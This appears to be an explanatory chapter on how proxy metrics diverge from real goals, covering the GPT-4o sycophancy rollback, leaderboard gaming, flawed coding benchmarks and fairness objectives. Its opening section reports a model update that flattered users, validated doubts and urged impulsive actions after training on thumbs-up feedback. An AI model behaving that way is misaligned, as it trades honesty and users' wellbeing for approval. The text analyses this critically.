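On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. They flattered users, and OpenAI says they also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

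The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in a signal's weight can reverse which of two answers scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points. Training favours the higher-scoring answer, so this change would push the model towards flattery.

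Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

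The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train it. A model that earned a thumbs-up through flattery would do well in both training and the test. Similarly, the city's complaint model passed its test because the test records were also complaints. The testers' impressions were vaguer than the A/B results, but the testers were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

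OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier version of the model, a rollback that took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and give more weight to its testers' judgement. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In its first account, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily. Long-term satisfaction is closer to actual benefit than a thumbs-up is, but it is harder to measure and takes longer to collect.

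The two accounts can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal, because they contain no test scores and the update changed several things at once.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Developers also use approval to compare models from different companies. On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. By early 2025, these scores greatly influenced the press and the AI industry.

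Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and could choose which one to publish. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

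The highest of many scores is likely to be too high by chance. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points. With that error, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average, since the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is typically two standard deviations above the mean.

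Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, reporting about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. They put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say that it disappears as new votes come in. If a model gains 20 points by luck from its first 1,000 votes and then receives 9,000 more, the error does shrink to about 2 points. Until then, the model can rank too high, including in the days after its release, when the press is most interested.

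LMArena also correctly points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. The site's ranking therefore cannot reliably separate models whose scores are this close. But this overlap doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because a company can pick the luckiest result even when every difference is due to chance.

When the versions differ, testing many of them finds the one that voters like best. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That version's advantage will persist however many new votes are cast, but it may only be better at pleasing the site's voters. In April 2025, the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison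 (2025). They then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts like those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that training can raise this kind of score more than it raises general ability.

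Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models on the site, and they disclosed this. LMArena says that every developer could test models privately and that its policy on this had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every private result and limit how many versions a developer can test. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It publishes scores only for models that the public can use. Willison objected that hiding the other scores encourages developers to game the ranking and conceals how well they are doing at building useful models.

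### What hundreds of benchmarks measure

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Its scores don't depend on voters' changing tastes, but someone still has to choose the problems. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. The review examined construct validity, which here means whether a score supports claims about an ability such as reasoning.

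About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored at least some answers by checking whether they exactly matched a stored answer. This method is easy and consistent, but it suits only questions with a single short answer. Just over half of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

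Even a sensible set of problems can cover less than its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed for students to take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would handle larger numbers.

Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. On a benchmark with 500 independent problems, a model that scores 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. An earlier review, *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), found that most of the 200 language and image papers it examined reported scores without error bars. It also distinguishes testing a learning method from testing an application. A researcher may reasonably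 use a simple average to compare two methods, but a hospital choosing software needs to know how the software will affect its own patients.

The review's percentages are approximate. When two experts independently assessed the same 46 articles, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, many of which test models on longer, more realistic tasks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses convergent and discriminant validity to examine what 56 benchmarks measure.

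### When the tests are wrong

Programming should be one of the easier skills to measure, because a computer can run the code. The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the problem is solved, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works.

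OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking software engineers to remove faulty problems from an older version of the benchmark. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

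These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of those problems were impossible and the rest had no faults, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, so there was little room left for legitimate improvement.

Other evidence suggested that some scores were too high. The projects are public, so models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. It was therefore impossible to tell from the score alone whether a model scored higher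 because of better programming or better recall.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. If that estimate is right, a model with an 80.3% pass rate must have passed broken problems amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Models can pass some broken problems because the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix is enough.

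Coding models have improved very quickly, and the faults in these tests are no reason to doubt that. But the faults make it hard to know what a score of 80% means for someone who wants a bug fixed.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Programmers call a proposed change to an open-source project a *pull request*. The people who run the project, its *maintainers*, decide whether to merge the change into the official code. They care whether it works and whether other people can read it and build on it.

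METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgement of code changes with the benchmark's test results. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. They didn't know who had written each change.

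The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of these had previously been merged. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different code or failed to fix the problem.

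The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults, and does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to current models. METR found some signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this depended on which models it included.

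Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement marked as a *blocker*. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. Ordinary tests run automatically, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Any tests that a model writes must fail on the original faulty code, to show that they can detect the problem.

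One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the other lines without it. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had said that code with this flaw could not be merged.

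Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It also requires models to do things that a request only implies, such as fixing the same bug elsewhere in the program. The table compares some models' scores on the two versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
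| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

SWE-2 was less than 5 points behind the leader on the old version and more than 21 points behind on the new one. The extra blockers alone could produce much of this change. Suppose a model meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all of them on 60% of tasks with 10 blockers and 49% of tasks with 14. For a model that meets each one 90% of the time, the figures are 35% and 23%, so the weaker model loses a larger share of its score even though neither model has become worse at programming.

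If the score is 45.5%, at least 45.5% of the solutions must clear every blocker, because a solution that clears them all can still lose points for style. The score doesn't measure the share of solutions that maintainers would merge.

FrontierCode's standards are closer to a maintainer's than those of SWE-bench Verified, but one maintainer wrote them for each task, and maintainers' judgements can vary. METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them in training, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to look for faults like those OpenAI found in the public benchmarks.

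### Twice as many changes

Merged code is only a means to better software. A count of merged changes comes from real work, but an employer can turn that count into a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at a company that told its staff to double their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer.

The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers who were there in both periods more than doubled their own numbers, so new staff do not explain the increase. Monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by about 70% in those months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose about twelvefold.

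The count is weak evidence of how valuable the extra changes were, because a developer can double it by splitting each change in two. To find out whether customers benefited, the company would have to look at what it shipped and whether people used it.

Releases and downloads are closer to what users receive, but both are imperfect measures. If a team merges twice as many changes a month but still releases one new version, people may be unable to review and test code as fast as AI writes it, or each release may contain more improvements than before. In the second case, counting releases would understate the benefit. Downloads also depend on advertising and on how much time people have to try new software.

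## The arguments of Lipton and Hooker about justice

Fair hiring is harder to measure than software quality, for which an employer can at least count releases and downloads. Two machine learning researchers, Zachary Lipton and Sara Hooker, have each argued that goals like fair hiring are left out of training and testing, and that people can suffer as a result. Neither wrote mainly about justice. Lipton asked why people want models they can understand, and Hooker asked why models treat some groups worse than others.

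### Why people ask for interpretable models

Researchers call a model *interpretable* if people can understand it, though they disagree about what that requires. In the 2016 paper, Lipton examined the reasons researchers gave for wanting such models. These reasons involved a mismatch between a model's test score and the real consequences of using it.

The argument depends on how scores work. Most metrics need only the model's predictions $\hat y_i$ and the correct labels $y_i$:

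$$\text{score} = m(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n;\; y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

Two models that make the same predictions get the same score. Suppose one hiring model marks applicants down for lacking experience, and another marks them down for having attended a women's college. If the same people in the test records fit both descriptions, the models get the same score, although only the first may be lawful. In the 2018 revision, Lipton points out that the reasons for a decision often matter, as when a court distinguishes murder from manslaughter. Someone who knows a model's score and still asks how the model works probably wants something the score doesn't measure.

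Lipton gives the example of a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality together, although developers usually can't optimise ethics or legality directly. In the revision, Lipton asks, "How would you go about writing a function that measures ethics or legality?" If developers could write one, they might add it to the objective and consider the problem solved. Productivity is easier to measure, but an employer who relies on managers' ratings also picks up the managers' prejudices.

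Fair decisions are only one of five reasons Lipton discusses for wanting interpretable models, along with trust, the search for causes, reliability in new conditions and useful information. On fairness, the paper states that accuracy and ranking accuracy offer "little assurance" that a model's decisions are acceptable. A police chief might trust a model to forecast recorded crime, but not to account for racial bias in the records or for the model's own effect on patrols.

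A demand for interpretability is a reason to ask people what they want, but it doesn't prove that the metric has left something out. Some people may want interpretability only because they feel more at ease with a model they understand, as Lipton accepts, and engineers often study a model to improve its score.

The title of *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) quotes an imaginary researcher who insists that doctors will reject a neural network's diagnosis unless it comes with an explanation. According to Lipton, few researchers ask what doctors and others would accept. Lipton wants them to find out before they design a method, and also to establish whether those wishes are reasonable and whether a model trained on labelled examples could satisfy them. For example, if people want a lender to understand what a loan is, explaining a model's predictions will not help, because the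 model has no such understanding. By contrast, a developer can build a classifier for ripe fruit without studying the fruit trade, because growers and engineers already agree on the task.

In medicine and lending, people may still disagree after researchers have asked them what they want. A patient may want a second opinion while the hospital wants shorter queues. Lipton recognises that someone must decide which wishes matter most, but offers no way to decide beyond including the people concerned in the discussion.

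### Hooker's imperfect objective

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Hooker (2021) argues that the choice of loss function and model design must affect who bears a model's errors, since it affects accuracy. According to Hooker, many researchers readily accept the effect on accuracy but still believe that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. In "The imperfect objective", the opening part of the Stanford lecture *ML beyond accuracy*, Hooker says that typical loss functions include no preference for fair, robust, interpretable or private models.

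Leaving fairness out of the objective does not make training neutral. Hooker compares a model to a house built from a fixed supply of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer for the other rooms. Most data sets have a few common features and a long tail of rare ones. Because training lowers the average error, the remaining errors tend to fall on people with the rare features. This becomes a question of fairness when the rare feature is a skin colour or a dialect.

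Hooker's evidence includes the compression experiments, in which pruning barely changed average accuracy but doubled one kind of error for older men. It also includes work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. Their method caps the influence of each record on a training step and adds random noise. It reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. A likely reason is that the model has few records of a small group to learn from, so the cap and the noise reduce its accuracy more on that group.

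The length of training also matters, because networks tend to learn rare and difficult features late. The hair-colour experiments by Sagawa and colleagues fit this pattern. With the same photographs and loss function, stopping ordinary training early hardly changed average accuracy but made accuracy on the worst group much lower.

Hooker also doubts that developers can fully repair the data. Rebalancing a data set requires the same group labels as reporting errors by group, and also labels for anything that could act as a proxy for group membership. These labels are often inconsistent. Hooker shows that people disagree about the race of a person in a photograph, and that ideas of harm vary between countries and over time. Even a simple repair can be hard to carry over to another language. Developers can reduce gender bias in English text by adding copies of sentences with "mum" and "dad"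 swapped, but in Portuguese, changing "my mum is a teacher" to "my dad is a teacher" alters every word except "is".

If developers can't remove all bias from the data, the harm depends on both the data and the design. Hooker concludes that designers share responsibility for it, and warns that blaming the data invites *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people fail to act because they expect somebody else to. The interviews with healthcare AI experts in *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* give this warning some support. Some developers and entrepreneurs agreed that bias was a problem but felt no duty to correct it because it was unintentional. One developer said, "we're using the data we can get". The interviews don't show that blaming the data caused this attitude.

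Even if a design choice contributed to harm, the designer may not be to blame, because they might have had no way of foreseeing it. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) separates the location of a bias from responsibility for it. Stinson draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who distinguishes recklessness, or knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, from negligence, or failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. By this standard, Hooker's argument is stronger now than it was before the compression experiments, because a hospital supplier that prunes a diagnostic model today without checking its errors by group is ignoring a published risk.

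### The shared thesis

Hooker's essay does not cite Lipton, and the two reach their conclusions separately. Together, their texts suggest an argument about justice that neither states in full.

| Step | Claim | Lipton | Hooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training and standard metrics reward accurate predictions and little else. | Argues this | Argues this |
| 2 | People also want fair decisions, which the usual objectives leave out. | Argues this, using hiring | Argues this |
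| 3 | Models with similar scores can treat people very differently. | Suggests this through examples | Argues this from experiments |
| 4 | In practice, developers cannot solve the problem by repairing the data alone. | Does not argue this | Argues this |
| 5 | Developers share responsibility because they choose how to formulate the problem and design the model. | Asks them to take formulation more seriously | Argues this for design |
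| Conclusion | Concern about justice should focus on the gap between what a system optimises and its real task. | Does not state this | Does not state this |

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly describes problems of fairness and bias as "fundamentally alignment problems", in which a system follows a reward that differs from people's true welfare. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) extends the idea by treating the task as a proxy for a real-world problem, the objective function as a proxy for the true objective, and benchmarks as proxies for real conditions. But it counts badly specified objectives as only one of several sources of misalignment.

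Steps 1 to 5 show that the gap can produce injustice and that developers can do something about it. To conclude that people should *focus* on the gap, one must also believe that it matters more than other sources of injustice or is easier to fix. On the second point, Hooker claims only that changing the design is often more feasible than collecting complete labels. She also says explicitly that she is not asking researchers to ignore the data.

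### The dispute over data

In June 2020, PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred pictures of faces, produced a white man when given a pixelated picture of Barack Obama. The Gradient records the argument that followed. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that PULSE relied on a collection of mostly white faces, and said the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

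LeCun answered that data was not the only cause, and listed five:

1. the data, including how people collect and format it
2. the features, meaning the properties of the input that the model uses
3. the architecture of the model
4. the objective function
5. the way people deploy the system

LeCun still considered data the main cause of bias in modern systems, because networks now learn features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design features by hand. Other researchers asked for evidence that data mattered most. Gebru urged LeCun to listen to scholars from marginalised communities, and left the discussion after he replied with a 17-part explanation of bias.

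The way PULSE works gives some support to both sides. It searches for a realistic face that, when shrunk, matches the blurred picture. Many faces do, and the objective does not favour Obama's over a white man's, so the training data could tip the result towards white faces. Better data would have helped, as LeCun said, but the data had so much influence because the objective allowed many faces, which is Hooker's point about objectives.

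El Mahdi El-Mhamdi, whose work on Goodhart's law appeared earlier, objected that the choice of loss function matters even with data on the whole American population. Suppose a blurred picture matches 70 light-skinned people with a skin brightness of 0.8 and 30 dark-skinned people with a skin brightness of 0.4. A model that must give a single brightness minimises squared error with the average, 0.68, and absolute error with the median, 0.8, which is the majority's value. This example supports the objection, since the output changes while the data stay the same. However, absolute error makes the output lighter here, whereas El-Mhamdi suggested it might make more people look Black.

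LeCun's preferred remedy was to train the model on equal numbers of examples from each category. This faces the difficulty with labels that Hooker describes, and sometimes no change to the data would be acceptable. Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The pupils' names were correct, so the data contained no error to fix, but the boards could have spread the delay by filling classes in random order.

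A fault attributed to biased data can sometimes also be described as a wrong choice of target. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that penalised applicants from women's colleges. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* attributes the fault to the data, which came from a workforce that was 60% male, with upper management that was 74% male. But those data may have accurately recorded who had succeeded at Amazon. If so, the mistake was to treat resemblance to past successes as a measure of how good an applicant would be.

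Other evidence against the data explanation is weaker than it looks. *Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) cites a study of systems that recommended research grants. Balancing the data and removing explicit signs of identity did not eliminate the systems' bias against Black researchers. But the systems were built on BERT, which had already been trained on a huge collection of text. LeCun had accepted that a model built on someone else's network inherits its biases, so the bias could still come from BERT's training data.

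Sagawa and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they kept the photographs the same and changed only the training. Their worst-group objective, with early stopping, more than doubled accuracy in the worst group, so the objective can matter a great deal. But the method needs a group label on every photograph, which weakens Hooker's claim that changing the design is less burdensome than repairing the data. Hooker's lecture lists worst-group training among the remedies for when developers have complete labels. Developers without labels can still avoid harmful compression, or look for problems by checking cases where a compressed model and the original disagree.

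### Would a readable model be fairer?

On another view, the main problem is that nobody can see how a model reaches its decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of PULSE's creators, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models they can understand instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. The Next Web (2020) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and reports that whether opaque models are more accurate depends on the problem and the kind of data.

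Rudin and Lipton both complain that research on interpretability has lost touch with real problems, but they differ on how much a readable model would solve. Lipton argues that people blame neural networks for faults shared by all models that learn from labelled examples. A simple weighted sum can also rely on accidental patterns, and it does not account for fairness. Its weights can also mislead. Lipton notes that flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the formula includes old age. Old people may be both more likely to be vaccinated and more vulnerable to flu, so a formula without age could make the vaccine look harmful.

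Two medical cases from earlier sections show that reading a model exposes a mismatch only if the mismatch produces a rule that looks wrong. Caruana and colleagues noticed the asthma problem because they could read a rule that doctors knew to be dangerous. If the health-cost algorithm had been a short formula in which past spending and serious diagnoses raised the score, every weight would still have looked sensible. Its fault was that it predicted cost, which anyone could have learned from the name of the label.

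Some critics object to the demand for interpretability because people usually want it for some further purpose, such as preventing discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial gap by comparing scores with patients' health, without needing to understand how the model worked. This fits Lipton's advice to ask what people want an explanation for. The objection is weaker when someone wants to challenge a decision. Lipton suggests that an explanation must then contain claims that could turn out to be false and offer a way to change the decision if they are. An audit of average results doesn't give a rejected applicant such claims or a way to change the decision.

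### When the objective suits its owner

Hooker and Lipton mostly write as if developers would build fairer systems once they understood the problem. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues doubt this in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018). Like Kasy, they point out that a company may choose a harmful objective on purpose. In that case, researchers who describe the harm as an accident of poor design are offering better tools to a company that does not want to use them.

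Correcting such a system for fairness can miss the injustice. Overdorf and colleagues give the example of Uber, which they say matches drivers with passengers to maximise profit and minimise drivers' wages. If drivers would earn $20 an hour under a fair arrangement but the system pays both men and women $12, comparing the two groups would reveal no problem. The same applies to a lender that spreads harmful loans evenly across racial groups.

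Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) make a similar argument about data. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, they ask why researchers talk about bias when they mean power, and want researchers to examine the historical inequalities and working conditions behind a data set.

A defender of the shared thesis could reply that Uber's objective still differs from a goal worth having, such as good transport with decent pay. That is true, but an engineer at such a company might accept all of Hooker's points about responsibility and still have no authority to change the objective, so others must act. Overdorf and colleagues call for regulation, taxation and democratic control of these systems, and for tools that let people resist from outside, as some already do. Residents have reported false road closures to the navigation app Waze to keep traffic off their streets, and Uber drivers have turned off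 their apps together to push up fares.

These tactics can also harm others, since diverted cars use other people's streets and passengers pay the higher fares. Overdorf and colleagues rely on individual examples, several from press reports, which show that the conflict of interest exists but not how common it is. They also accept that better design is "absolutely necessary". Both diagnoses can be right about the same company, which may deliberately choose a harmful objective and also fail to notice that its model makes more errors for some groups.

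### Optimisation as a moral choice

Even well-meaning developers make moral choices before they write an objective. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) divide an optimisation problem into the options, the objective, and the constraints that every acceptable option must meet, and argue that values affect all three.

In one of their examples, a city can pay private companies to run its transport or run it as a public service. Both arrangements take account of access and cost. Suppose each bus trip to a poor district loses $100. A company that maximises profit, with a contract that requires at least four trips a day, will run four. A public agency that maximises trips on a budget of $1,000 a day will run ten. The two problems are

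$$\max_x \; -100x \;\text{ with } x\ge 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x \; x \;\text{ with } 100x\le 1000,$$

where $x$ is the number of trips. Both solutions are optimal, and the difference between four trips and ten comes from treating access as a constraint or as the objective.

Hooker's lecture describes fairness as a constraint on optimisation, but Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint rules out some options without giving any reason to do better than the minimum. Making a value the sole objective can also be absurd, since a car designed only for safety would never move.

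The list of options can also exclude the fairest one, as when a bail model leaves out the option of sending reminders of the court date. Laufer and colleagues add that defining a problem's options involves an assumption about who gets to choose. For example, a model for setting a fine may reduce the fine to a dollar amount and leave out the public deliberation that would normally produce it.

They also warn against treating "optimal" as a synonym for "justified", since any decision is optimal for some objective. For a decision $d$, it is enough to choose

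$$u(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=d,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Someone who has already decided whom to dismiss could therefore construct an objective that recommends exactly those dismissals.

A numerical objective may also rank options that have no ranking. A hiring panel may judge that neither a strong researcher nor a gifted teacher is the better candidate. If the two were equal, one more published paper would make the researcher better, but the panel may still judge that neither is better. An objective function must put the researcher above, below or level with the teacher, so it cannot represent the panel's view. The panel could still use a model for narrower questions, such as whether each candidate meets the job's requirements.

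These arguments support the first two steps of the shared thesis because they show how much a formal objective leaves out. They also give reason to doubt that a better objective would be enough. Laufer and colleagues want people who use optimisation to document and defend their choices, rather than to abandon the method.

### A perfect match to an unjust task

Suppose a lender wants customers who will pay late fees for years without clearing their debts. It has accurate records of who did so in the past, and its model predicts this perfectly for every group. The practice is still exploitative, even though the model's objective matches the lender's goal exactly.

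Lipton noticed this kind of problem in the courts. In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Lipton writes that it seems reasonable to argue that punishing people for their predicted risk is usually "fundamentally unethical", however fair the predictions, but treats the matter as outside the paper's scope. Lipton's later work addresses justice more directly, including *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) and *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, written with Fazelpour and Danks.

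Whether the lender disproves the shared thesis depends on what "the real task" means. If it means whatever the institution wants, the thesis fails, because the lender has eliminated the mismatch and still acts unjustly. If it means what the institution *ought* to do, every injustice is a mismatch by definition. The thesis then holds but gives little guidance, because people must know what justice requires before they can measure the mismatch. Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment avoids this ambiguity. The lender's model is directly aligned with its operator but not socially aligned, because it treats borrowers unjustly.

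Arriagada-Bruneau argues that treating fairness as something to compute encourages people to overlook such cases. Developers then correct error rates while the institution and its purpose stay the same. Arriagada-Bruneau cites Hooker in support and says Hooker calls for scrutiny of the wider social systems around a model. This goes further than Hooker's essay, which is mostly about design choices such as compression, privacy methods and the length of training.

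In the lender's case, closing the gap does harm, because each improvement in the model's accuracy helps the lender find more of the people it wants to exploit. One of the questions in Lipton's 2017 paper is whether people's wishes are reasonable. That question therefore has to be answered before anyone tries to close the gap, and the borrowers must be among those who answer it.

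## Fairness metrics as optimisation targets

If the usual objective leaves fairness out, a developer can try to put it in. The developer picks a *fairness metric*, a statistical condition that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups, and trains the model to be as accurate as possible while meeting it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|m_a(\theta)-m_b(\theta)\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

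Here $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the values of some rate in groups $a$ and $b$, such as the share of people the model rejects, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the developer will accept. Training now accounts for the gap between groups, which it used to ignore. But equal rates are a proxy for fair treatment and, like other proxies, can diverge from the goal.

### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a court uses a model to label defendants as high-risk or low-risk. Let $S$ be the predicted probability of a new arrest, $D=1$ a high-risk label, $Y=1$ a new arrest and $A$ the defendant's group.

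*Demographic parity* requires the same share of each group to receive the label:

$$P(D=1\mid A=a)=P(D=1\mid A=b).$$

*Equal error rates*, also called equalised odds, require the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group:

$$P(D=1\mid Y=0,A=a)=P(D=1\mid Y=0,A=b),$$
$$P(D=0\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(D=0\mid Y=1,A=b).$$

*Calibration* within groups requires a score to mean what it appears to mean, whoever receives it:

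$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=b)=s.$$

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity suitable for jobs or university places, where a law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. The public argument about COMPAS was over two other fairness conditions. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, correctly replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups.

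### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

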